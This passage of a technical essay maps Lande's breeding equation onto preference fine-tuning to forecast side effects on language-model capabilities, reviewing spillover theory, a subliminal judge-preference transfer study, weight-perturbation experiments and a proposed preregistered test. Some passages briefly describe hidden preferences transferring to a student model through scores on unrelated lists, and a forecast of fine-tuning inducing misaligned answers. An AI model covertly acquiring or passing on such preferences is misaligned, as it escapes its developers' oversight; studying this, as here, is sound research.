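$$\Delta c_k \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(r,\,u_k)\big], \qquad u_k(x,y) = \nabla c_k^\top M\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

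$u_k$ is the influence of a response on capability $k$, meaning how fast the capability changes when training makes that response more probable. A polite reply to a greeting has an influence on arithmetic even though it contains no arithmetic to score. Selection for politeness harms arithmetic if, among replies to the same prompt, the polite ones have a lower influence on arithmetic. This influence can't be determined from the text alone, because it depends on the weights of the model that produced the reply.

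The KL penalty does not appear in the formula because its gradient is zero at the reference model. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not affect the initial change in their experiments.

The covariance between reward and a visible trait, used for prompts like those in training, is a special case of the formula. Suppose every prompt has its own parameters, $M$ is the inverse of the Fisher information (which measures how strongly the parameters affect the response probabilities), and $c_k$ is the average of a trait $s$ on a training prompt. The influence of a response to that prompt is then the response's value of $s$ minus the average, and the formula reduces to $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)$.

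*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to stop models refusing harmless requests, splits the effect of training on one prompt on the model's response to another into three factors. The first is how the loss pushes the model's raw scores for possible tokens on the training prompt. The second, the neural tangent kernel, multiplies the gradients of the two prompts' scores and determines how that push changes the scores on the other prompt. The third converts the new scores into probabilities. The study applied this formula only to the first token of a response, because later tokens complicate the calculation.

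### The counterpart of the G matrix

To treat several capabilities at once, stack their gradients as the rows of a matrix $J$. Suppose that the reward depends on the weights only through these capabilities, one of which is politeness. By the chain rule, $\nabla R = J^\top\beta$, where $\beta_j$ is the effect of capability $j$ on the reward with the others held constant. Substituting this into the update gives

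$$\Delta c = \eta\,\big(J M J^\top\big)\,\beta.$$

Apart from the learning rate, this is Lande's equation with $JMJ^\top$ in place of $G$. An off-target capability has $\beta_k = 0$, so it can change only through the entries of $JMJ^\top$ that link it to rewarded capabilities, which are the shared-parameter covariances. Defining $\beta$ as a derivative, rather than by regression as Lande and Arnold did, is also normal in genetics. For example, *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives Lande's equation from the Price equation by assuming perfect transmission and taking the slope of log fitness at the population's average traits.

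The word "covariance" is literal here. If we make many copies of the model and add a small random change with mean zero and covariance $M$ to the weights of each, then to first order the covariance of capabilities $j$ and $k$ among the copies is $\nabla c_j^\top M\,\nabla c_k$, the entry of $JMJ^\top$ in row $j$ and column $k$. The population here is a set of slightly different models, whereas in the earlier calculations for a single prompt it was a set of responses.

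The genetic matrix has the same structure when written out gene by gene. Adding up each gene's contribution of $2q(1-q)ab$, where $q$ is the frequency of one variant, gives

$$G_{XY} = \sum_i a_i\,\big[2q_i(1-q_i)\big]\,b_i.$$

The lists of gene effects, $a$ and $b$, correspond to two rows of $J$, and the bracketed terms correspond to a diagonal $M$. A weight that the optimiser leaves frozen cannot contribute to a response, just as a gene with no variation cannot.

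Omitted traits are a problem here too, because $J^\top\beta$ is not the whole reward gradient if the reward depends on something outside the list of capabilities. The product $\nabla c_k^\top M\,\nabla R$ avoids this because it does not require a list.

The matrix $JMJ^\top$ is symmetric whenever $M$ is. Selecting for politeness therefore changes arithmetic at the same rate as selecting equally strongly for arithmetic changes politeness. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for the one-step influence of two inputs on each other. The genetic version held roughly for four generations in Falconer's mice. In language models, the symmetry may fail if the optimiser adapts to its training data, because the politeness and arithmetic runs would then have different matrices $M$.

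### How the optimiser can decide the sign

Take a model with only two weights. Raising either weight by one unit would raise the reward for politeness by 1, so $\nabla R = (1, 1)$. Arithmetic rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and falls by 1.5 per unit of the second, so $\nabla c = (1, -1.5)$. The learning rate is 0.01. Compare plain gradient ascent with an optimiser that moves the first weight four times as far, so that $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$:

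| Optimiser | Change in the weights | Change in reward | Change in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | (0.01, 0.01) | +0.02 | −0.005 |
| M = diag(4, 1) | (0.04, 0.01) | +0.05 | +0.025 |

If politeness is the only rewarded capability, the covariance between politeness and arithmetic is $-0.5$ with plain gradient ascent and $+2.5$ with the other optimiser, even though the starting model, training data and reward are the same. If arithmetic is scored as the share of correct answers, the score falls by half a percentage point with plain gradient ascent and rises by two and a half points with the other optimiser.

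The same numbers could describe two genes that both lengthen ears. The first also raises protein, and the second lowers it more strongly. If the genes are equally variable, selection for long ears lowers protein. But if the first gene's variants are equally common and the second gene's rarer variant has a frequency of only 0.067, the first gene has four times the variance, and the same selection raises protein. The sign reverses easily because the covariance is a small difference between two larger contributions. If each weight affects arithmetic and the reward in the same direction, no positive scaling factors can reverse the sign.

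Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, rescales the weights in roughly this way. Frank's 2025 article shows how it fits into a general equation for learning and selection:

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi.$$

The force $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, the metric $M$ rescales it, the bias $b$ covers changes such as momentum from earlier updates, and $\xi$ is noise, for example from training on a random sample of the data. Lande's equation is the term $Mf$, with the covariance matrix of the traits as $M$ and the selection gradient as $f$. In plain gradient ascent, $M$ multiplies every entry by $\eta$. In Adam, it multiplies each entry by

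$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $v$ is a running average of that weight's squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. (Here, $\eta$ is part of Frank's $M$.) Adam therefore takes relatively small steps along weights whose gradients have recently been large or noisy. In the two-weight example, it would produce the factor of 4 if $\sqrt{v}$ were 0.25 for the first weight and 1 for the second. It would also add momentum, which the example leaves out.

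Like the Price equation from which Frank derives it, this equation is a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, so it can't show that a forecast will be accurate. It is still useful for comparing breeding with training because it separates what the reward favours from how easily each parameter moves. In evolution, the population's existing variation determines $M$, whereas people who design learning algorithms choose it. The equation describes changes in the parameters themselves, so when the parameters are weights, a forecaster still needs $J$ to convert weight changes into changes in capabilities.

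### Repeating the calculation over many updates

The first-order formula applies to one small update. Summing it over a whole run using the starting gradients is accurate only if those gradients stay roughly constant. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime, in which the model behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning works this way in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They extended the theory to Adam and fine-tuned models on 14 language tasks. Kernel behaviour was common when they used a prompt to turn the task into predicting a missing word, which resembles pretraining. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning close to linear.

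A weaker condition may be enough to forecast whether a capability will improve or decline. If the relative influences of training examples stay stable, a capability that improves at the start may keep improving, even if a forecast of the size of the gain becomes inaccurate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity between two inputs' gradients stayed fairly stable while a network learned to recognise handwritten digits. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one training example on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning also changes which responses the model samples, and therefore which influences enter the covariance.

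### A lower limit on spillover

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change how it answers questions about others. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona, even on questions that had nothing to do with birds. The experiment did not use preference fine-tuning, but it raises the same question of why a narrow change spreads.

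Awasthi and colleagues proved that spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. They define it as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other set of inputs. Their proof has three steps:

1. To change its outputs on the training examples, the model has to move its weights by some minimum distance. If the outputs must change by $\|r_0\|$ in total, and no weight change of length 1 can change them by more than $\sigma_{\max}$, the distance is at least about $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$.
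2. Gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely along combinations of the training examples' gradients. These combinations form the tangent space of the training set.
3. If every direction in that space also affects outputs on the other inputs, those outputs must change too.

The tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, measures the effect in the third step. It is the root-mean-square change in the other outputs per unit of weight change, taken in whichever direction of the tangent space affects them least. With outputs on their original scale, the theorem states that

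$$\text{spillover} \ge C\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

for some positive constant $C$.

For a linear model with a single training example, the calculation is exact. Suppose the example's gradient has length 5 and training has to raise the model's output on that example by 1. Gradient descent then moves the weights a distance of 0.2 along the gradient. If moving one unit in this direction changes the outputs on other inputs by 2 (root mean square), training changes those outputs by 0.4. Avoiding this would require moving the weights in a different direction, but gradient descent moves them only along the example's gradient.

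Keeping the weights close to their starting values does not prevent spillover. Halving the step in the linear example halves the change in the other outputs, but it also halves the intended change, so the ratio between them stays at 0.4 to 1. The proof depends on the weights moving only a little, because this keeps the model nearly linear and confines the update to the tangent space. A small KL divergence on the training prompts does not rule out spillover either, because it limits changes only on those prompts.

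The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for preference fine-tuning. It applies to training with a squared loss until the model fits the new outputs. Preference methods use other objectives, although Awasthi and colleagues expect that the argument could be adapted to other training algorithms. The theorem also assumes that there are few training examples compared with the number of weights, and its guarantee weakens as examples are added. Because $\gamma$ depends on the least influential direction, the bound is zero if even one direction does not affect the other inputs. With tens of thousands of comparisons, as were used for InstructGPT, the bound could be close to zero even if typical directions have large side effects.

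The researchers tested the theory on three small models: a linear model, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer followed by a small network. They trained each model on 5,000 artificial inputs from two groups, A and B, then changed the labels of between 8 and 100 examples from A and fine-tuned on those. Inputs from each group lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the groups shared. With 32 examples, the average squared change on group B was as follows:

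| Model | No shared directions | All six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention layer and small network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Each figure is an average over 40 trials. The two-layer network showed a similar trend. In the attention model, a penalty on weight changes greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the groups shared many directions.

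In another experiment, the researchers gave both groups the same mean but spread group B's inputs more widely. This put B's inputs farther from the training examples on average, yet spillover increased. The result counts against the idea that only nearby inputs are affected. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because larger inputs also make a linear model's outputs more sensitive to its weights.

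Even where the bound applies, it gives the size of a change in outputs but not its direction, because squaring removes the sign. The same spillover could correct wrong answers, make right answers wrong, or change the wording of answers without affecting the score. Predicting whether arithmetic improves still requires the signed product $\nabla c_k^\top M\,\nabla R$. Awasthi and colleagues did not test language models, and they say that confirming the explanation in such models would require more detailed experiments.

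### Preferences hidden in a judge's scores

A language-model experiment comes closer to testing the signed formula. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a judge model's preference for an animal could transfer to a student model that never saw the animal's name. The student wrote only lists of invented words or lists of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, either given an instruction such as "You love elephants" or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student trained on these scores for 80 GRPO updates.

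For every run, the researchers trained a second student from the same starting weights with a judge that preferred a different animal. They compared how much each student had shifted toward one animal's name over the other on 40 test items. This comparison removes changes that both judges cause, such as learning the list format. The researchers tested 48 combinations of two student models (each with between one and two billion parameters), two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the starting model produced too few valid lists.

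In 18 of the remaining 46 combinations, the students shifted toward their judges' animals by a statistically significant amount. Six of the 18 used only numbers. The shifts were small. On average, the relative probability of the animal names differed by about 7% between the two students. Only two combinations showed any sign of a change in the animal the student named in its sampled answers, and neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests.

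To check the cause, Kim and Choi split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. In two combinations, they trained on the average alone, and the shift disappeared, although the students moved about as far from the starting model as before. The small difference between the judges therefore caused the side effect.

Their formula for the first update is the covariance derived above. The capability is the student's preference for one animal name over the other, and $u_k$ is the influence of a list on that preference. The student shifts toward the judge's animal if the judge gives higher scores to lists with a positive influence. Kim and Choi calculated the correlation between influence and the difference in the two judges' scores before training. They then measured how much of it came from visible features of the lists: the frequencies of letters and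 common letter pairs for invented words, and 14 statistics for numbers. Here are four of the combinations:

| Student, type of judge, list and animals | Correlation before training | From visible features | Remainder | Shift after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned, words, otter and beaver | 0.180 | 0.073 | 0.107 | +0.026 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, numbers, warbler and slug | 0.332 | 0.191 | 0.141 | +0.036 |
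| Llama, instructed, numbers, sloth and lemur | 0.218 | −0.012 | 0.231 | +0.060 |
| Llama, instructed, numbers, shrew and cuttlefish | 0.415 | 0.012 | 0.403 | +0.007 |

The shift is half the difference between the two students' changes in log-probability ratio. The first three shifts were significant, and the last was not.

Visible features explain part of the correlation in some cases. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and many number judges favoured larger or smaller numbers. But in the sloth and lemur case, the 14 number statistics explain none of the positive correlation, and the student still shifted. This is the best evidence in the study for a side effect that no measured response trait explains, although the 14 statistics could have missed a visible pattern. Even where letters or number sizes explain part of the correlation, a forecaster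 who listed traits such as politeness, length and accuracy would have overlooked them.

The results of changing the judge support the idea that the link depends on the student's weights. Kim and Choi replaced the judge with a model from another family that had the same stated preference. The new judge's scores still reflected that preference, but it favoured different lists, and no combination showed a significant shift. The average shift over the 46 combinations fell from 0.016 to 0.002. Predicting the side effect therefore requires the judge's actual scores and the influence of each response in the particular model being trained, not just the judge's stated preference.

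The researchers also used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. These judges again scored only lists of invented words or numbers. The researchers trained 40 pairs of students in each of 12 combinations. The three combinations with the weakest correlations before training showed no significant shift at any point. In the other nine, the shift after eight updates had the predicted sign. By the end, six combinations had shifted significantly, but two of these had moved against the judge's preference. The largest change in the answer that the students' probabilities favoured was about one percentage point.

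Across 35 combinations for which Kim and Choi had eight versions of each judge, the average correlation before training was moderately related to the size of the final shift ($r = 0.49$), but predictions for individual pairs of students were no better than chance. When the researchers applied the starting gradient to the responses sampled during training, it predicted the right direction for 55 of 102 pairs. They also recalculated the gradient at saved points in 12 pairs and multiplied it by the actual weight changes. This gave the correct sign for 59 of 60 intervals, but it can't predict the shift in advance because the weight changes are known only after training. The first-order calculation was therefore accurate over short intervals, but the starting gradient was out of date after about 16 of the 80 updates.

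The optimiser also mattered. Kim and Choi calculated each list's influence for plain gradient ascent but trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Between 76% and 85% of the plain gradient passed through the student's processing of the first input token, compared with at most 13% of AdamW's first step. Blocking this route during training did not remove the shift. A forecast based on the plain gradient would therefore have attributed most of the effect to weights that AdamW barely moved.

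## What would have to be measured before training

Breeders estimate the G matrix from relatives of the animals they are about to select. A developer about to fine-tune a language model has no such obvious population to measure. If politeness and arithmetic covary, this could mean that politer models are better at arithmetic, or that a model's politer answers contain better arithmetic, or that the weight changes that make a model politer also improve its arithmetic. These are different quantities, and they can have different signs. A developer could measure five kinds of covariance before training:

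| What varies | Cost | What the covariance could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | Almost nothing, because the scores are public | Missing scores of another published model |
| One model's responses to the same prompt | Sampling and scoring a few thousand responses | Style and content of answers to prompts like those in training |
| Random changes to one model's weights | Testing hundreds of altered copies | Early changes in any benchmark, if the optimiser treats all weights alike |
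| Earlier fine-tuning runs from one model | Dozens of training runs, unless they already exist | Changes in any benchmark under a similar reward |
| Weights, by calculation from gradients | A backward pass for every test question, with access to the weights | Changes in any benchmark over the first few updates |

### Published models

Covariance is easiest to get from public leaderboards. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that account for most of the differences among models. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variance.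 The first three together explained about 97%.

Later collections look similar. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), two components were enough to describe the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Such components are useful for estimating missing scores in a leaderboard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ruan and colleagues' method predicts performance better than scaling laws based on compute or parameter counts.

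If these correlations replaced the G matrix, however, they would predict that nearly all capabilities rise or fall together, whichever one the developer rewards, so a model could hardly become more helpful while getting worse at translation. The correlations are so strong because published models differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, and larger models trained on more text are better at nearly everything. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But preference fine-tuning changes neither the model's size nor its pretraining data.

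Breeders face the same problem when they compare populations from different farms. The farm with the richest soil may have both the longest ears of maize and the most protein, even if genes for long ears lower protein on every farm. Suppose three language models score 40, 60 and 80 on both helpfulness and translation, and preference fine-tuning raises each model's helpfulness by 2 points and lowers its translation score by 2. Across all six models, tuned and untuned, the two scores have a correlation of 0.99, although tuning always moves them in opposite directions.

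Ruan and colleagues also predicted the gains that stronger models would get from what they call post-training interventions. These were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is prompted to reason step by step, and self-consistency, which selects the most common of several answers. Neither changes the model's weights, so the success of these predictions is no evidence about fine-tuning.

### Responses of one model

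The covariance among a model's responses to the same prompt has the best forecasting record so far. To forecast changes in headings, lists and length, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from each starting model and scored them with the old and new reward models. All their scoring, sampling and reward-model training took less than 100 GPU-hours, compared with 770 for the 54 main training runs. The method also worked when they switched to GRPO and divided each reward by its standard deviation within the prompt. Of 24 forecasts, 22 had the same sign for every starting model, and all 22 signs were correct.

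Training on chat prompts changes translation through the shared weights, so this covariance can't predict the change. A developer could sample translations and score them with the reward model, but the result would describe the effect of training on translation prompts instead.

### Random changes to the weights

An experimenter can estimate $JMJ^\top$, the counterpart of $G$, without calculating gradients, by making small random changes to the weights of many copies of the model and testing each copy. Gan and Isola (2026) ran such an experiment in *Neural Thickets*, but their purpose was to show that random search near a pretrained model can compete with ordinary fine-tuning.

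They used Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each model they made 500 copies, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights. They tested the copies on seven tasks: four in mathematics, and one each in programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They then converted each copy's score on each task to a percentile rank among the 500 and correlated the ranks between tasks. Their summary measure is

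$$D = 1 - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation over all pairs of tasks. $D$ rose steadily with model size, so the average correlation fell.

Gan and Isola conclude that the altered copies are specialists, which improve on one task while getting worse on others. A falling correlation alone doesn't establish this. When $D$ is 1, the tasks are uncorrelated on average, and only a value above 1 would mean that copies ranking high on one task tend to rank low on others. The average correlation among seven tasks is at least $-1/6$, so $D$ cannot exceed 1.17. Gan and Isola describe the accuracy maps for three of the mathematics tasks as "largely uncorrelated", which points to correlations near zero rather than clearly negative ones.

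Percentile ranks also don't show whether a copy became worse than the original. For the largest model, 64% of the copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so a copy at the 40th percentile did at least as well as the original even though most copies ranked above it. Finding a trade-off requires measuring how many points each copy gained or lost relative to the original.

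If the correlations for fine-tuning were also near zero, rewarding one capability would on average leave the others unchanged. But random noise may be a poor model of fine-tuning. Noise of equal size in every weight corresponds to plain gradient ascent, whereas Adam rescales the update to each weight. Gan and Isola's code also reused random numbers for weight matrices of the same shape, so the changes were not fully independent. When they corrected this, the accuracy of their search on one task hardly changed (from 54.0% to 55.6%), but they did not report the effect on the correlations.

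Another reason for caution is that fine-tuning may use a few particular directions of change, and the covariance along those directions could differ from the average over random ones. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the random search on 18 models and, for 12 of them, found copies that scored higher on GSM8K. They also found that adding one fixed vector to the internal activity at each layer, the same for every input, reproduced the benefit of fine-tuning. Average accuracy across 17 tasks was 0.620 before training, 0.745 with LoRA (a standard method that trains a small set of added weights) and 0.746 with the fixed vectors.

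A benchmark score can also combine several traits. Gan and Isola improved the GSM8K score of a three-billion-parameter model by pooling the answers of their best 50 copies. Pooling corrected wrong answers on 12.3% of the questions and fixed only the answer's format on 19.0%. Two mathematics tests could be correlated just because they require the same format.

The experiment takes a lot of compute if the only aim is a forecast. By Gan and Isola's accounting, testing one response takes a quarter of the compute that GRPO uses for a training response of the same length. Testing 500 copies on seven tasks, with 1,000 questions per task, requires 3.5 million answers. That takes about as much compute as eight or nine GRPO runs, each with as many responses as one of Wang and colleagues' main runs.

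### Earlier fine-tuning runs

Falconer estimated a genetic correlation in mice from their responses to selection. Similarly, an experimenter can fine-tune one reference model on several rewards, measure every capability after each run, and calculate how the changes covary. If these runs use the same optimiser, learning rate and prompts as the planned run, the experimenter doesn't have to guess $M$.

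Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, trained 20 policies from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, each on a different simple reward such as readability, formality or vocabulary diversity. On a common set of responses, they calculated each policy's log-ratio $\phi_k(x,y)$, the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under policy $\pi_k$ to its probability under the reference model. The 20 weight updates were nearly orthogonal, but the log-ratios overlapped much more. The log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did, where directions that contribute little variance count for less. Comparing raw weight changes can therefore miss similarities in how the updates affect responses.

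The overlap makes it possible to predict a policy for a new reward without training it. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, and every policy is optimal for its own reward, the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\,\phi_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Hamidieh and colleagues found the weights $\alpha_k$ by scoring a sample of responses with the new reward and regressing the scores on the log-ratios, using only differences among responses to the same prompt. About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough for fairly stable weights. The same regression gives a coverage score, which is the share of the variation in the new reward that the log-ratios explain on prompts left out of the fit.

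The researchers tested the coverage score by leaving out one policy at a time and predicting it from the others. They did this for the 20 GRPO policies, 20 DPO policies trained on the same rewards, and ten PPO policies trained on public reward models. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

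Coverage is therefore a useful warning, but no single threshold works everywhere. For the GRPO and DPO policies, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.3 based on an earlier trial with the same policies. None of the PPO policies reached it, so the researchers split those at the median. For four other reward models, coverage was near zero, yet the predictions recovered more than half of the reward gain.

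Even when a forecast of reward is correct, the forecast of behaviour can be wrong. For DPO policies with high coverage, the median prediction recovered 69% of the reward gain, but only three of the nine predicted policies were closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Two policies can earn the same reward through different behaviour, and side effects are changes that the reward does not measure.

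Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the most useful preview would be of unintended effects, such as changes in unrelated capabilities, but they state that they have not tested whether PoEM predicts them. The test would be simple because the combined policy can answer any prompt. A developer could run the policy on an arithmetic benchmark before training, then compare its score with the trained model's. One known danger is that the calibration sample may miss a rare response that earns a very high reward, in which case coverage can look good while the prediction is badly wrong.

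There is evidence from training on checkable answers that earlier runs predict benchmark results. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 runs from two base models on competition mathematics. The runs differed in data and algorithm, and most came from other research groups. On problems that the base model rarely solved, one earlier run predicted a new run's gains with a rank correlation of 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other. The best predictor that didn't require an earlier run was a larger model's success rate on the same problems, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.22.

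The gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25, so a covariance measured on one model may be of little use for another. Breeders prefer a G matrix from the same stock for the same reason. But these gains were intended effects, and no one has tested whether side effects repeat as reliably from run to run.

### Gradients

A developer with access to the weights can calculate the product $\nabla c_k^\top M\,\nabla R$ directly. A benchmark score changes in jumps as answers become right or wrong, so the calculation needs a smooth substitute, such as the probability of the correct answer. A forward and backward pass takes about three-quarters as much compute as a GRPO training response of the same length. Gradients for 52 benchmarks with 1,000 questions each would therefore take less than half the compute of one of the comparison runs above.

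*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) provides evidence that gradients can be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong after fine-tuning. The study took questions with negative gradient similarity, for which the training update should make the answer worse, and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. On ARC, a set of science questions, the numbers were 72 and 3. These counts leave out any questions that improved, so they do not give the change in the total score.

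Gradients measured before training also go out of date, as they did early in Kim and Choi's runs. A developer could recalculate them during training, but then the forecast would no longer be made beforehand.

### How much data the estimates need

A useful forecast has to cover many capabilities. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most earlier studies of forgetting evaluated only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in practice. If a developer tracks 52 metrics, the covariance matrix contains 52 variances and $52 \times 51/2 = 1{,}326$ covariances, or 1,378 numbers. Twenty earlier runs supply only $20 \times 52 = 1{,}040$ measured changes, which is too few to estimate the matrix without further assumptions.

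One solution is to assume that a few common factors cause all the covariances. With three factors, plus a separate variance for each metric, the matrix has 205 free parameters. If the reward is already known, the experimenter can instead treat it as one more capability and estimate only its 52 covariances with the others, without estimating the full matrix. This is the same shortcut as in Robertson's theorem, and it works with both random weight changes and gradients.

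Each estimated correlation still has a sampling error. If the true correlation is near zero, the standard error from $n$ independent runs is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

With 20 runs, the standard error of a correlation estimate is 0.23 if the true correlation is zero, so an estimate anywhere between $-0.45$ and $+0.45$ is compatible with no relationship. With 500 random weight changes, the standard error is 0.045. Reaching the same precision with training runs would require about 500 of them. If none of the 1,326 pairs were truly correlated, about 66 would still appear significant at the 5% level.

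The benchmark scores have errors too. An accuracy of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. If the developer tests the model before and after tuning on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. Using the same questions both times is better. If tuning turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is $\sqrt{0.10/1000}$, or 1.0 point. That is still too large to detect a loss of one point reliably. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take 16,000 questions.

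Errors in the scores also pull correlations toward zero. Suppose the true changes in two capabilities each have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, and the measurement errors are independent and equally large. Half of the variance in each measured change is then measurement error, and a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3 on average. Twenty runs could hardly distinguish this from zero. This may have lowered the correlations in Gan and Isola's experiment. If the same added noise changed the scores of larger models less, measurement error alone would make the correlation fall with model size.

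Measurement errors can also create correlations. Duan calculated each run's gain on a problem by subtracting an estimate of the base model's success rate on it. If that estimate is too low, every run appears to have improved on the problem, so the runs seem to agree. When Duan used separate baseline samples for the two runs in each comparison, the correlations fell from 0.52 to 0.37 and from 0.34 to 0.28.

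### A preregistered test

No published study appears to have forecast, before training, how preference fine-tuning would change capability benchmark scores, but several have made similar forecasts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data would raise a model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 25.8%, and it rose to 30.0%. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets the task of estimating the probability that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples will make a model choose misaligned answers more often. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts fine-tuning performance from dataset statistics and short trial runs. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) identifies the subjects in which fine-tuning did the most damage, but only after training, because it compares the tuned model with the original.

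A direct test could start from one small supervised model and 30 reward models. The researchers would assign 20 of the reward models at random to the earlier runs and keep ten for the test:

1. Train one policy on each of the 20 rewards and measure its changes on 12 off-target capabilities, with 4,000 questions for each. The standard error of a change would then be about half a point, under the same assumption about changed answers as above.
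2. Estimate the covariances from responses, random weight changes, earlier runs and gradients.
3. For each of the ten new rewards, publish a forecast of every capability's change, in points and with an interval, before training starts.
4. Train three policies with different random seeds on each new reward and measure the changes against a fresh test of the reference model.

This design requires 50 training runs. They would take about 700 GPU-hours at the rate of Wang and colleagues' main experiment, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This estimate doesn't include the benchmarks or the altered copies.

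The forecast from earlier runs could be very simple. If the new reward is approximately a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_j$, the forecast for capability $k$ is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta_{kj},$$

where $\Delta_{kj}$ is the change in that capability in earlier run $j$. The 20 earlier runs would also have to fix the strength of selection for the other forecasts. Otherwise the researchers could adjust it after seeing the results.

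All the forecasts should compete against simple baselines:

- no change in any capability;
- each capability's average change over the 20 earlier runs;
- the change in the earlier run with the most similar reward;
- a common rise or fall in all capabilities, in the proportions found across published models;
- a change proportional to the expected KL divergence, although *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that its relation to forgetting differed between datasets;
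- an extrapolation from the first tenth of the planned training run.

A suitable score is the share of the squared changes that a forecast explains,

$$1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta - \hat\Delta)^2}{\sum \Delta^2}.$$

A forecast of no change scores zero, and one with larger errors scores below zero. Comparing the three seeds would show how much of the change is repeatable, which limits how well any forecast can do. The 120 forecasts would cover only ten independent rewards, so the confidence interval should come from resampling the rewards. A covariance forecast would succeed if it beat the best baseline and the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. With ten rewards, the test could detect only a fairly large advantage.

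The researchers would also need rules for excluding failed runs. To check that each policy had learned the preferences, they could use Kim and colleagues' measure, the share of unseen comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability. Wang and colleagues excluded conditions in which more than 10% of responses reached the length limit, and the same rule would work here.

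The analysis should be fixed in advance, because Wang and colleagues' results show that the choice of analysis can change which forecast does better. In their planned analysis, the direct covariance forecast clearly beat the forecast from listed traits. In an unplanned analysis that left out length and used a single coefficient for the remaining traits, the direct forecast explained 38% of the change, while the forecast from listed traits explained 69%.

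The average change over earlier runs may be the hardest baseline to beat. If it predicted side effects as well as the covariance forecasts did, developers would not need the genetic equations, because the side effects would not depend on which preferences the training rewarded.

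## Measured capability changes and how well a covariance model fits them

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence has to come from studies that, for other reasons, measured capabilities before and after fine-tuning. None of them estimated the covariances first, so their results can't confirm a forecast, but they can show how well the covariance model fits. If shared-parameter covariances cause the side effects, different rewards should harm different capabilities, even when training starts from the same reference model, and some off-target capabilities should improve. If training a model to reason makes it less safe, training it to be safe should also make it worse at reasoning.

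### InstructGPT

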